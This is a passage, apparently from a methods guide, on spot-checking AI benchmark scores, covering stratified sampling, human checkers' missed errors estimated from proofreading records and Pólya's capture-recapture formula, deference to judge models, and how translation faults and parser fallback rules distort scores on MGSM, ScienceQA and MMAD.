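In stratified sampling, the checker divides the records into groups, called strata, and samples each one separately. This guarantees that small groups appear in the sample. Of the roughly 46,500 dated documents that Bubula and colleagues studied in Berlin, only 225 were from the 15th century. A simple random sample of 300 documents would contain one or two of these on average, and none almost a quarter of the time. The same study also suggests stratifying by document length, since OCR confidence was lower and more variable for very short and very long documents.

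If the strata have different sampling rates, the checker has to weight the results by the size of each stratum:

overall error rate = sum of (share of all records in the stratum × error rate in the stratum)

Bicknese stratified the Making of America books by length and sampled the shortest books at ten times the rate of the longest. In an estimate for the whole collection, a sampled page from the longest books should therefore count ten times as much as one from the shortest. Bicknese weighted all sampled pages equally in calculating that 89% were acceptable, so that figure describes the sample better than the collection.

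Evaluators often stratify by task or model. *LogicSkills* (2026), a test of formal logic, reports a check of 100 extracted answers balanced across task types. A first evaluator flagged five of the extractions, and a person then reviewed those five and 10 of the other 95. Only one of the 15 was a clear extraction error, and the reported accuracy is 98% to 99%. That figure depends heavily on the first evaluator, because finding no errors in 10 unflagged answers is consistent with an error rate of about a quarter among all the unflagged answers.

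Two-stage sampling first selects clusters and then records within them. Bicknese drew titles and then pages, Conway and Bronicki drew volumes and then images, and an evaluator would draw tasks and then attempts. Two-stage sampling saves work when each new book or task takes time to open and understand, but it reintroduces the design effect. Each HathiTrust sample had about 89 images from each of 1,000 volumes. If ρ were only 0.1, those 89,000 images would give about as much precision as 9,100 independent ones.

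### Using the judge's verdict to save human work

Stratification can also make an estimate more precise if errors are much more common in some strata than in others. Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues tested this on models that judge how relevant a document is to a search query (*Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, European Conference on Information Retrieval, 2026). They simulated spot-checks on three collections that already had human judgments. In each simulation, they drew one model judgment at a time, looked up the human label, and stopped when the 95% interval extended no more than 0.05 on either side of the estimate.

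The most useful basis for the strata was the model's own label. Every model made more mistakes with some labels than with others. Merlo and colleagues first estimated the average distance between the model's labels and the human ones. On the TREC Robust 2004 collection, the estimate for Llama 8B required about 1,045 human labels with simple random sampling and 246 with a stratum for each label, a saving of 76%. The smallest saving, for another model and collection, was 12%. Stratifying by the model's probability for its label as well raised the largest saving to about 85%.

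The stratified method did badly at estimating Cohen's kappa on the same Robust collection. It required more human labels than simple random sampling for all three models, and for one model the number rose from 1,298 to 3,025. The formula for kappa requires a fair number of records from every stratum, but more than 85% of the documents were in the "irrelevant" stratum. For Qwen 30B, the true kappa was 0.211. The stratified estimates with three strata averaged 0.130, outside the intended margin of 0.05, while those from simple random sampling averaged 0.217.

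An evaluator with right-or-wrong scores could put the ones and the zeros in separate strata. But the stopping rule of Merlo and colleagues relies on the Wald interval, which has no width when the sample contains no errors. If a parser is right 99% of the time, the first few records checked would probably all be correct, and the check would stop almost at once unless the evaluator had set a minimum sample size.

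### Passing or failing a batch

A checker who only has to decide whether to accept a delivery can use acceptance sampling, which gives a pass or a fail instead of an error rate. The Biodiversity Heritage Library's *QA Sampling Chart*, simplified from standard industrial tables, is for batches of scanned books. In a batch of 9 to 15 items, staff check 3, and the batch fails if any of them is faulty. In a batch of 281 to 500, they check 50, and the batch fails if five or more are faulty. Faults include missing pages, cropped text and the scanner operator's fingers, and an item with several faults counts once.

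A batch can pass even if it has many errors. If one item in ten is faulty, a large batch still passes about 43% of the time. A batch with four faulty items in its sample of 50 passes, although the 95% Wilson interval for its error rate runs from 3% to 19%.

The chart's author adds, "Unfortunately, I have no instructions as to how to select the sample set." Without such instructions, the chart's numbers guarantee very little. A batch can be whatever books are on a cart, and if staff check the top 50, they may miss a fault that affected only the books scanned earlier.

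The DFG test is also a form of acceptance sampling, but it requires the supplier to prove its claim, so it is much stricter than the library's chart, which accepts a batch when the result is in doubt. To accept a claim of 96% accuracy, the checker must find at least 489 of the 500 characters correct. A text that is exactly 96% accurate would average 480 and pass only about 2% of the time. To pass nine times in ten, a text would have to be about 98.4% accurate.

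An evaluator who will publish scores if no more than two of 100 sampled are wrong is doing acceptance sampling, and should choose that limit based on how often it would let a bad scorer pass. If the scores fail and the evaluator repairs the parser, the next check needs a new sample, because the repair was designed to fix the errors in the old one.

### What happens to the records left out

An error rate applies only to records that could have been sampled, so Bicknese's results don't cover tables or illustrations. Bicknese replaced each such page with the next suitable one, which made a page following an illustration more likely to be sampled, since it could be drawn by its own number or by the illustration's.

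Unparseable responses pose the same sampling problem in AI evaluation that tables pose in OCR proofreading. Suppose a model gives 1,000 responses, the parser fails on 100, and the scorer marks all 100 as incorrect although 60 contain the right answer. Of the other 900 scores, 9 are wrong. Checkers who sample only from the 900 will estimate an error rate of 1%, but the rate for the whole evaluation is 69 in 1,000, or 6.9%.

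Evaluators can instead drop unparseable responses from the benchmark score as well. The score then covers only the questions on which the model gave a parseable answer. If 700 of 1,000 responses are scored as correct and 100 are unparseable, the score is 70% if those 100 count as wrong and 77.8% if they are dropped. If all 100 were in fact correct, the score would be 80%.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, found that one task left out unparseable answers in this way for nine of 10 models. Even a few such answers can noticeably change a score. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, counting three unparseable replies as wrong would lower Claude Fable 5's score by 1.2 percentage points, to 81.0%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 0.6 points, to 73.7%.

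There are arguments both for counting unparseable answers as wrong and for excluding them. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, counts them as wrong, along with refusals, so that every model faces the same questions and none can gain by declining the hard ones. The drawback is that a parser fault then looks like a mistake by the model. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that its parser succeeded on 98.7% of a stratified sample of 500 responses checked by hand. It attributes the failures to the models, which had contradicted themselves, buried the answer or repeated characters endlessly, and for that reason excludes them from its accuracy figures. But if the models were at fault, that is a reason to count the responses as wrong.

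Whichever policy evaluators choose, they can report how many responses it affects. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) excludes unextractable responses from the score but reports the extraction rate for each model and benchmark. Of 102,048 responses, 101,977 received a score, so the other 71 could hardly change the overall average. Evaluators can put such responses in a separate stratum for a spot-check, and read them all when there are only 71.

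## How many errors do human checkers miss?

The sample-size calculations assume that checkers notice every error in the sample. In practice, checkers overlook some errors and occasionally mark a correct record as wrong. Proofreading offers a way to measure how much they overlook, because when several people read the same page in turn, the later readers find some of the errors the earlier ones missed.

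### What later readers find

Distributed Proofreaders is a volunteer organisation that prepares scanned books for Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Volunteers compare the OCR text with the page image and correct it. A book normally goes through three rounds of proofreading and then a formatting round. In about 2008, some volunteers studied the proofreading records to find out when a page needs no further reading. They posted their analyses on a project wiki, including their doubts and disagreements, so the figures are informal.

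One analysis in Distributed Proofreaders' *Confidence in Page Tests* covers 3,462 pages. On 1,973 of them, nobody changed anything after the first round. The second round found something the first had missed on 870 pages, the third found an earlier miss on another 401, and the formatting round did so on another 218. Each number is roughly half the one before, so the volunteers inferred that each round finds about half of the remaining errors. If so, about as many errors remain after a round as that round corrected. The evidence is rough because the analysis counts pages, not errors, and formatters also make changes unrelated to earlier mistakes.

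The volunteer who compiled those page counts also used 23,552 pages to check whether experience helps. Third-round readers changed 71% of the pages they received from people who had proofread fewer than 100 pages, and 40% of those from people who had proofread 100 to 999. The share rose to 44% and then 49% for the two most prolific groups, perhaps because they worked faster. The wiki's table shows that these percentages are the share of pages that the next reader changed in any way, so they can't be read as detection rates, even though the wiki describes them as the share of corrections that people missed.

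A volunteer examined 1,241 pages of finished text that had been through two or three rounds and counted 100 significant errors, or one per 18,540 characters. That is close to the Text Creation Partnership's limit of one in 20,000, although the two projects counted errors differently. The pages came from nine groups of books. The French books had the highest rate, one error per 7,430 characters, and most of those errors involved accents and old spellings. The best group had one per 96,830, but that figure is based on only two errors. All these rates are minimums, because the volunteer must have missed some errors too.

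### Ten rounds on the same book

If each round removes half of the errors, enough rounds should remove nearly all of them. The volunteers tested this by sending books through the first round ten times, with each pass starting from the text produced by the last. Distributed Proofreaders' *Confidence in Page Perpetual P1* describes the design, which kept every pass open to beginners. The first book was *The Planet Strappers*.

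Distributed Proofreaders' *Confidence in Page Algorithm* reports that in the eighth round of checking this book, proofreaders found one OCR error that the previous seven rounds had missed and one error that a proofreader had introduced. In the tenth round, they found no OCR errors. But they changed 37 words in every 10,000 in that round, compared with about 11 in the fourth. Many of the later changes involved hyphens, dashes and ellipses. The rules for these were confusing, and some proofreaders undid others' changes.

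The volunteers estimated a "noise floor" of about one altered word in 2,330 across all the books in the experiment. Once a text reaches that level, readers make about as many changes in each new round as in the one before, however few real errors are left. The volunteers concluded that proofreading until nobody changes anything won't work with first-round readers. For the same reason, someone who spot-checks AI scores can't assume that every score a checker marks is wrong.

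### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Two people who check the same material independently can estimate how many errors they both missed. The mathematician George Pólya proposed the method in 1975. Suppose a text contains E errors. The first reader finds each one with probability p and the second with probability q, so they can be expected to find these numbers:

A = pE (first reader)

B = qE (second reader)

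C = pqE (both readers)

Multiplying A by B and dividing by C cancels the unknown probabilities:

AB / C = (pE × qE) / (pqE) = E

Together the readers have found A + B − C different errors, since adding A and B counts the shared ones twice. Subtracting this from AB / C gives the number that both missed:

errors missed by both = (A − C)(B − C) / C

For example, after the first round of proofreading *The Planet Strappers*, two groups of volunteers worked separately from the same text, one in the normal second round and the other in the experiment. A contributor to the wiki counted the "real" errors they found, leaving out dashes, ellipses and line-end hyphens. Each group found 55 errors, and 40 of these were the same. The estimate of errors missed by both is (55 − 40)(55 − 40) / 40, or about 5.6. Each group also found 40 of the other's 55 errors, which gives a detection rate (the share of existing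 errors that a checker finds) of 73%.

The wiki's table lists 73 known errors after the first round. The two groups together found 55 + 55 − 40 = 70 of them, so only 3 were missed by both. The wiki says that the number known to remain was about three times the estimate of 5.6, but that seems to be based on 18, the number that each group missed on its own. With counts this small, the estimate has a standard error of about 3, so it is compatible with 3 remaining errors. The true number could also be above 3, because some errors may never have been found.

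Klazar (2026), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, proves that Pólya's estimate becomes reliable as the number of errors grows, provided that the readers work independently and every error is equally easy to find. The proof's guarantee is cautious, so if two readers each catch 75% of errors, the text needs about 37,000 errors before the estimate is guaranteed to be within 10% of the true number 95% of the time.

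### Why the estimate is usually too low

Some errors are harder to find than others, and this can make Pólya's formula underestimate how many both readers missed. Suppose a text has 100 errors, 50 easy to find and 50 hard. Two readers check it independently, each with a 90% chance of finding an easy error and a 30% chance of finding a hard one. On average, each reader finds 45 easy errors and 15 hard ones, or 60 in all. Both find the same 40.5 easy errors and 4.5 hard ones, or 45 in all. Pólya's formula then gives (60 − 45)(60 − 45) / 45 = 5 errors missed by both. The real number is 25, nearly all of them hard.

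The estimate fails because both readers find the same easy errors. Their large overlap suggests that they are thorough, when they have merely been thorough about the same half of the errors. If the two readers have the same detection rate for each error, the size of the shortfall depends on how much that rate varies from one error to another:

estimated total = true total / (1 + variance of the detection rate / square of its mean)

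In the example, the mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.09, so the estimated total is 100 / 1.25 = 80.

Software inspectors have the same problem. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested estimates of this kind on requirements documents that professionals had inspected at a NASA centre. The researchers already had a list of the defects in each document, so they could compare the estimate from every combination of inspectors with the real number. The estimates were generally too low, and no method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With three, even the best method was typically off by more than 27%. With four or five, methods that allow for some defects being harder to find than others were typically off by 5% to 16%.

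In *The Planet Strappers*, too, some errors were harder to find than others. The first and second rounds each removed about three quarters of the known real errors, but the normal third round removed only 9 of the remaining 18. The volunteers thought such a drop might happen because the errors left after two rounds are the hard ones, or because readers get bored and inattentive when there is little to find.

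### Rare errors are easier to miss

Psychologists have found something like the second explanation in other kinds of checking. People who search for something rare, such as a weapon in airport baggage, miss it more often than they would if it were common. Researchers call this the prevalence effect.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells, even though they knew the proportion in advance. As cancerous cells became more common, the students missed fewer of them and raised more false alarms.

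Taking a majority vote of seven students made the misses at 10% slightly worse. If three people each have a probability p of noticing an error, the probability that at least two of them notice it is:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three checkers work independently and each has a probability p of noticing an error, a majority of them is less likely to notice it than a single checker whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.4, for example, the majority notices the error only 35% of the time. If the evaluator instead follows up every record that at least one checker marks, the chance of catching the error rises to 78%, but the evaluator also has to follow up more false alarms.

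The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. In every condition, 20% of the images to be labelled showed cancerous cells. These images were mixed with others whose answers were already known, and people got feedback on the known ones. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the known images for some people and 50% for others. The people who saw 50% missed fewer cancerous cells in the images to be labelled but raised more false alarms.

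A good parser may be wrong on 1% of records, far fewer than 10%. Comparing an extracted answer with a response is a different task from judging an ambiguous cell, and the miss rate could well be lower. Still, a checker who did well on a batch full of errors may not do as well on one that is nearly clean.

Seeing an error may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent whose work sometimes contained a non-obvious defect. They resolved 12 of 24 of these defects when the previous task had ended in a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the failure and the defect. The numbers are small, and *Looks Fine to Me* describes the effect as suggestive. People who missed a defect were often highly confident in their work, so an evaluator can't rely on checkers to report how well they are doing.

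### When the checker can see the machine's answer

Checkers who are shown the judge model's verdict and asked whether it is right tend to agree with it. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) calls this the "rubber-stamp effect" and warns that fatigue and repetition make it worse.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) describes a 410-person experiment on how a language model's suggestions affect human judgments. In the main part, people assigned themes to 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York. Five people read each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. When people worked without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the themes it had suggested. When people saw the suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them. The suggestions made people more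 confident but didn't save time.

The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better. Schroeder and colleagues calculated its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 when compared with labels from people who had worked alone, and 0.79 when compared with labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

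Choosing themes involves some interpretation, so people may have accepted some suggestions because they were reasonable alternatives. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four hard two-choice questions each, with definite answers, on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. After guessing, each person could question a language model, GPT-3.5, which they knew to be right most of the time. When asked directly, the model answered three of the four questions correctly.

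People moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong. On average, the shift was equivalent to going from 50% to 69% confidence in the model's answer when it was wrong, and from 50% to 82% when it was right. After talking to the model, they answered 71% of the questions correctly, compared with 75% for the model alone. Some people also read arguments for both answers before they talked to the model. This helped them on the questions the model got wrong, but made no significant difference to their overall accuracy.

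A simple precaution is to hide the machine's answer until the checker has recorded their own. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of who is speaking in short texts, annotators saw the model's labels only after making their own initial judgements. For *MIRROR* (2026), a test of how accurately models assess their own limits, one author labelled 420 items without seeing the automated scores, then compared the two sets of labels. The two sets differed on 42 items, which the author reviewed.

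By contrast, *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) reports that people checked 272 scored results by hand "against the recorded automated verdict" and agreed with the verdict 96% of the time. If the checkers could see the verdict as they decided, some of that agreement may be deference. The two audits covered different material, so the difference in their agreement rates can't be used to estimate how much.

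Hiding the machine's verdict from the human checker shows the evaluator only where the two disagree. If both make the same mistake, nobody looks at the record again.

### Correcting for misses and false alarms

Suppose a checker finds six errors in 300 records and is known to find 60% of the errors present. The six are then about 60% of the total:

estimated errors = errors found / detection rate = 6 / 0.6 = 10

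Correcting for missed errors raises the error rate from 2% to about 3.3%. The same correction applies to the 830 transcription errors that proofreaders found in the Deutsches Textarchiv sample. If they caught three quarters of the errors, the sample contained about 1,100.

Finding no errors in a sample is weaker evidence of a low error rate when checkers miss some errors. If checkers catch every error, finding none in 300 records puts the 95% upper bound on the error rate at about 1%. The bound rises to about 1.7% (1% / 0.6) if they catch only 60% of errors.

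The detection rate has to come from a source other than one inspector's counts, because those counts can't separate the number of defects from the inspector's skill at finding them (Gadrich and Katriel, 2017, *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*). For example, one would expect a count of six from 10 errors and a detection rate of 60%, or from 20 errors and a rate of 30%.

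This correction also assumes that all six errors are real. When errors are rare, even a careful checker can flag more correct scores than wrong ones. For example, if 1% of 10,000 scores are wrong, a checker who flags 80% of the wrong scores and 2% of the correct ones will flag 80 wrong scores and 198 correct ones.

| | Checker marks it wrong | Checker marks it right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score is wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
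| Score is right | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Of the 278 scores that the checker marks as wrong, 198 are right, so about 71% of the marks are false alarms. The apparent error rate is 2.78%, almost three times the true one. Dividing by the detection rate would make the estimate worse, raising it to about 3.5%. A correction has to take out the false alarms as well:

true error rate = (share marked wrong − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

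With these numbers, the formula gives (0.0278 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.01, or 1%. But the result is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. If the evaluator assumed a rate of 1.5% instead of 2%, the formula would give 1.6%. At 2.5%, it would give less than 0.4%.

It is safer to have a second person compare the 278 marked records with the original responses. If that person identifies every false alarm, 80 real errors remain, and dividing by the detection rate of 80% gives the correct total of 100. This takes little work because the second person reads fewer than 3% of the records. But the second person won't see the 20 errors that the first checker missed, so the evaluator still needs to know the detection rate.

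### Testing the checkers

An evaluator can measure a checker's detection rate by planting errors. The evaluator changes some correct scores to wrong ones, mixes them in with the rest, and counts how many the checker catches. The evaluator must keep a list of the planted errors to exclude them from the scorer's error rate. The false alarm rate is the share of records known to be correct that the checker marks as wrong.

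Suppose the checker catches 30 of 50 planted errors. The detection rate is 60%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 46% to 72%. If the checker found six errors, as in the earlier example, the actual number could be anywhere from about 8 to 13, before allowing for sampling variation. With only a handful of planted errors, the interval would be too wide to be of much use.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in the output of an AI judge that rates teaching videos from 1 to 5, changing some scores by at least two points. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated the videos on their own. They then saw the judge's scores and explanations and recorded how far they agreed with each one. The researchers told them that the judge could be wrong, but not that they had planted errors.

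The experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors that the researchers considered valid. They also rejected 10% of the scores that were about right. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. Even when they noticed a problem, they often left their own ratings unchanged. They revised 21% of their ratings where the judge's score was a planted error and 17% where it was about right.

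Checkers with these rates would be poor at spot-checking an accurate scorer. If 10 of 1,000 scores were wrong, they would catch four or five of the errors and flag about 99 correct scores as wrong.

A planted error tests a checker fairly only if it resembles natural errors. Briand and colleagues cite an objection from software testing that artificial defects are much easier to find than real ones. If so, planted errors make checkers look better than they are. Changing a score from 1 to 0 beside an obviously correct answer is an easy test. A harder test would copy a typical parser fault, such as recording a number from the middle of the working that looks like a final answer.

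The kind of error matters too. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI systems that review research. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions of information from a paper. Although these checkers were machines, the result is a reason to test whether people notice missing material too. Litvak notes that nobody knows how closely the planted errors match those in real papers.

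Planting many errors may also keep checkers more alert than they would be in an ordinary batch. This can help them catch more errors, but the measured detection rate may then be too high to apply to batches without planted errors. Planting a few errors in every batch, and spreading them out, keeps the test closer to the checkers' normal work.

Planting errors shows how many a checker misses, but not whether the other errors it reports are real. *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of mistakes in published AI papers, therefore tested its automated checker in two ways. People reviewed every problem the checker reported in 60 papers to see which were real. The researchers also inserted 90 mistakes into copies of papers and counted how many the checker found.

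Blind double review needs no artificial errors. Two people check the same records without seeing each other's marks, and someone then compares the marks with the original responses to remove false alarms. Suppose one checker found 12 real errors and the other found 10, with 8 in common. The first checker found 8 of the second's 10 errors, a detection rate of 80%, and the second found 8 of the first's 12, or 67%. Pólya's formula gives (12 − 8)(10 − 8) / 8 = 1 error missed by both.

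That estimate is probably too low, for the reasons that applied to proofreaders. It would be even lower if both checkers had seen the judge's verdicts, because they would tend to miss the same persuasive mistakes. False alarms raise the estimate if they are left in, because two people rarely raise the same one by accident, so A and B increase but C doesn't. An evaluator can plant a few errors in a batch that two people review blind, and see whether the planted errors and the formula give similar detection rates.

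### When experts disagree about what is correct

All these methods require knowing which records are wrong. OCR text can be checked against the page image, but there is no equivalent for the quality of a teaching video or an answer to an open question.

In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people and a judge model independently assessed the same 60 test cases from an AI application. The judge agreed with one person on 80% of the cases and with the other on 73%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.44 for the first person and 0.15 for the second. An evaluator who hired only one of them would therefore have found either moderate agreement or agreement little better than chance, depending on which person they hired.

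The experts in the teaching study also differed. Before they saw the judge's scores, their agreement was 0.38 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two people. One researcher then settled a reference score for each item after reading the experts' ratings, their discussion and the judge's comments. The judge looks considerably better against this reference, which took its own comments into account, than against the consensus of the experts who had rated the videos without help. Its scores were on average 0.55 points from the reference and 0.85 points from the consensus, about as far as a typical expert was.

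A detection rate has no clear meaning when experts can reasonably disagree about a score. If one expert marks a score as wrong and another accepts it, the second may have missed an error or may hold a different view. Pólya's formula would count the disagreement as a miss. Planting errors doesn't solve the problem, because the evaluator has to choose errors that everyone would recognise. Dong and colleagues excluded 8 of the 34 scores they had altered, because the experts' consensus was unclear or checking the score required knowledge from outside the video. Their 44% detection rate therefore applies to verifiable errors and may be too high for others.

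An evaluator can count disputed scores separately. If experts agree that 6 of 300 scores are wrong and can't agree on another 24, the error rate in the sample is between 2% and 10%, depending on how the disputes are resolved. Asking a senior expert to decide would produce a single figure, but that figure would partly reflect the expert's opinions.

Experts can agree and still be wrong. One of the teaching videos placed DNA replication in prophase I, a stage of cell division, when it happens earlier. The AI judge flagged the mistake, but all twelve experts initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct, including one who said they didn't know enough to judge it.

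## Where do conversion errors enter an AI evaluation, and how common are they?

ScienceQA is a multiple-choice science benchmark for models that read both text and images. Its official parser accepts an answer only in the form "The answer is B." Llama-3.2-11B-Vision usually wrote "The answer is (B)." and scored 44.8%. When Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, changed the parser to accept both forms, the score on the same stored responses rose to 74.3%.

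The original parser had failed on 507 responses, 84% of the total, and 460 of these contained an answer in parentheses. When ScienceQA's parser finds no answer, the scorer picks one of the options at random, and about 30 points of the 44.8% score came from these random picks.

Conversion errors can enter an evaluation when someone scans or translates the questions, when software stores the model's response, when a parser extracts the answer, and when software shortens the record of a long task so that a judge can read it. Measured failure rates for answer extraction range from less than 0.1% to more than 90% of responses, depending on the model, the questions and the parser.

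### Scanning and translating the questions

MGSM is a set of 250 school mathematics problems that professionals translated from English into ten languages. Models tend to score lower on the translations. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) found in *Mind the Gap... or Not?* that this was partly because some translations had changed the question. One English problem asks how many girls are not in the girl scouts, and the German version asks how many are. In another, a seller rounds prices to the nearest dollar in English and always rounds them up in German. An orange that costs "5 less" than a watermelon in English costs "5 times less" in German.

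If translating a question from English into German changes its correct answer, a model that answers the German question correctly gets a zero, because the answer key belongs to the English one. Such mistranslations look plausible because the German sentences read normally.

After Peter and colleagues corrected the questions, GPT-5's score in German rose from 93.6% to 99.6%. They had also reworded 22 of the English questions, mostly to remove ambiguities, and this raised GPT-5's English score by 2 points. Faulty translation therefore probably accounts for about 4 of the 6 points gained in German, or ten questions out of 250.

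This estimate is rough because of how the researchers found the errors. They looked for translated questions that most of the strong models got wrong, had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate these again, and checked whether models could now solve them. If not, they repeated the process or reworded the question. Revising questions until models can solve them tends to raise the scores. The method also misses translation errors that don't stop most models from giving the expected answer, such as "Thursday" for "Tuesday" in one German question.

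Scanning could change a question in similar ways. If OCR software misses the superscript in 10², a printed exam question will have 102 in the dataset, while the answer key is still based on 100. Peter and colleagues studied only translation, so their figures don't show how often scanning causes such errors.

### Capturing and storing the response

Most evaluations send questions to a model through a programming interface and get plain text back. Collecting responses from a chat website is harder. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* used an automated web browser to do it. One website turned long pasted questions into file attachments, which changed what the model received, so the software entered the text directly into the chat box. The software also had to remove buttons, citations and duplicated text from the responses before scoring.

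The researchers saved each complete web page and extracted the response later. This is like keeping the page images in a digitization project. If the extraction is faulty, they can repeat it without querying the model again.

A response can also be incomplete. Evaluators usually limit how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may write, and if a model reaches the limit before giving its answer, the parser has no answer to find. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* reports that accuracy fell from 72% to 44% when reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, had only 1,024 tokens. The resulting zeros are correct if the evaluator wants to know how well a model does with 1,024 tokens, but if the evaluator set the limit only to save money, many of them reflect the limit more than the model's ability.

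Hasan and Lwowski checked whether truncation explained their parsing failures. On MMAD, a benchmark about defects in industrial products, they had limited answers to 16 tokens because the questions ask for a single letter. Raising the limit to 64 reduced the failure rate from 29% to 27% for Pixtral-12B and from 37% to 33% for Llama-3.2-11B, so truncation explained only a small share of the failures. Most occurred because the models described the picture or answered in words instead of giving a letter.

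### One failed extraction, step by step

Peter and colleagues first scored MGSM with a parser from Kaggle, a website that hosts benchmarks and datasets. The parser was written for English number formats, but a model answering in French might correctly end its response with "Réponse: 2.000", using a dot to separate the thousands in 2000.

1. The parser finds the keyword "Réponse" and discards everything before it.
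2. It deletes any commas, because English uses them to separate thousands. There are none here.
3. It takes the last number it finds, "2.000", and treats the dot as a decimal point.
4. It removes the zeros after the decimal point, and then the point itself, which leaves "2".
5. The scorer compares 2 with 2000 and records a zero.

A French decimal comma causes the opposite problem. If the model writes "2,00", the parser deletes the comma and extracts 200.

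The software doesn't report a failure in either case, because the parser found a number. The log lists the model's answer as 2 when the correct answer is 2000. A checker who sees only the extracted answer and the key will agree with the score of zero.

Peter and colleagues replaced this parser with one that takes the last number in the response and drops two zeros after a dot or comma. They warn that it could fail on other tests, but it suited this one, where all the answers are whole numbers. These are GPT-5's scores in French with each combination of parser and questions:

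| | Kaggle parser | New parser |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Corrected questions | 88.0% | 98.4% |

The new parser alone recovered 25 of the 250 questions, slightly more than the corrected translations did. With both changes, the gap between English and French shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three questions.

The largest effect was in Bengali, where Gemma 3 27B often wrote its answers in Bengali digits. With the new parser, its score on the original questions rose from 45.2% to 86.4%. Someone who saw only the lower score would have concluded that the model was bad at mathematics in Bengali.

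### When the parser finds nothing

A scorer needs a fallback rule for when the parser can't extract an answer from a response. Hasan and Lwowski read the official scoring code of eight published benchmarks and found several different rules. None of the benchmark papers reports how much its rule contributes to the scores.

| Benchmark | What the scorer does if the parser fails |
|---|---|
| MMAD, OmniMedVQA, PMC-VQA | Chooses the option whose spelling is closest to the response |
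| MMMU, ScienceQA | Chooses an option at random |
| POPE | Chooses "yes" |
| MathVista | Has a language model extract the answer first, then chooses the closest option |
| MathVision | Marks the response incorrect |

The closest-spelling rule can produce strange results. One MMAD question asks whether a part is defective, with the options "Yes" and "No". A model replied, "The object is a nail." The scorer measured "Yes" as closer to this sentence than "No" was, so it marked the reply correct.

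To measure the effect of such rules, Hasan and Lwowski stored responses from five open models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, then scored the same text under different rules. On MMAD's 1,670 questions, Pixtral scored 65.6% with the closest-spelling rule and 44.4% when unparseable responses counted as wrong. Llama scored 74.1% and 52.2%, respectively. The other three models always gave a clean letter, so the choice of rule did not affect their scores.

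These comparisons show that the rules disagree, but not which one is right. To find out, people read 130 of the MMAD responses and recorded which option, if any, the model had chosen. They did not see the answer key or the automated scores. The parser had failed on 110 of these responses, and the other 20 served as a comparison. Two people independently read 40 of the responses and agreed on 38.

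The model had chosen an option in only 23% of the 110 failures, yet the closest-spelling rule marked 72% of the responses correct. Marking them all wrong would also have been a mistake, because 17% of them gave the right answer in words.

The researchers then counted the errors of the closest-spelling rule in both directions. For PMC-VQA, a benchmark of questions about medical images, they used labels from a judge model, Claude Opus 4.8. This model had agreed with the human label on 127 of the 130 MMAD responses.

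| Benchmark and model | Responses checked | Points given wrongly | Points withheld wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMAD, Pixtral | 65 | 40 | 0 |
| MMAD, Llama | 65 | 25 | 4 |
| PMC-VQA, Pixtral | 48 | 5 | 2 |
| PMC-VQA, Llama | 48 | 4 | 15 |

The researchers deliberately chose mostly MMAD responses on which the parser had failed, so the counts aren't error rates for the whole benchmark. The same kind of rule can make scores too high on one benchmark and too low on another. PMC-VQA's scorer applies the closest-spelling comparison to every response, even when the parser has already found a letter. On 153 of 600 questions, it replaced a correct letter from Llama with a different option.

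Hasan and Lwowski found no robust change in how the models ranked when they changed only the fallback rule. The top model changed only on MMMU, and that could easily have been due to chance. Changing the parser itself had more effect. Accepting the second spelling on ScienceQA moved Llama from last place to fourth. The audit covered only five models, none of them large or commercial, so the rankings had little room to change.

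A low failure rate doesn't guarantee correct scores either. When a reasoning model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, was tested on MMAD, the parser found a letter in every response, but the model often repeated the options in its working before it answered. Of MMAD's thirteen scoring scripts, eleven keep the last letter they find and two keep the first. The model scored 68.9% with the first letter and 78.4% with the last, which matched its stated answer in every case checked.

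### How often parsers fail, and what it costs

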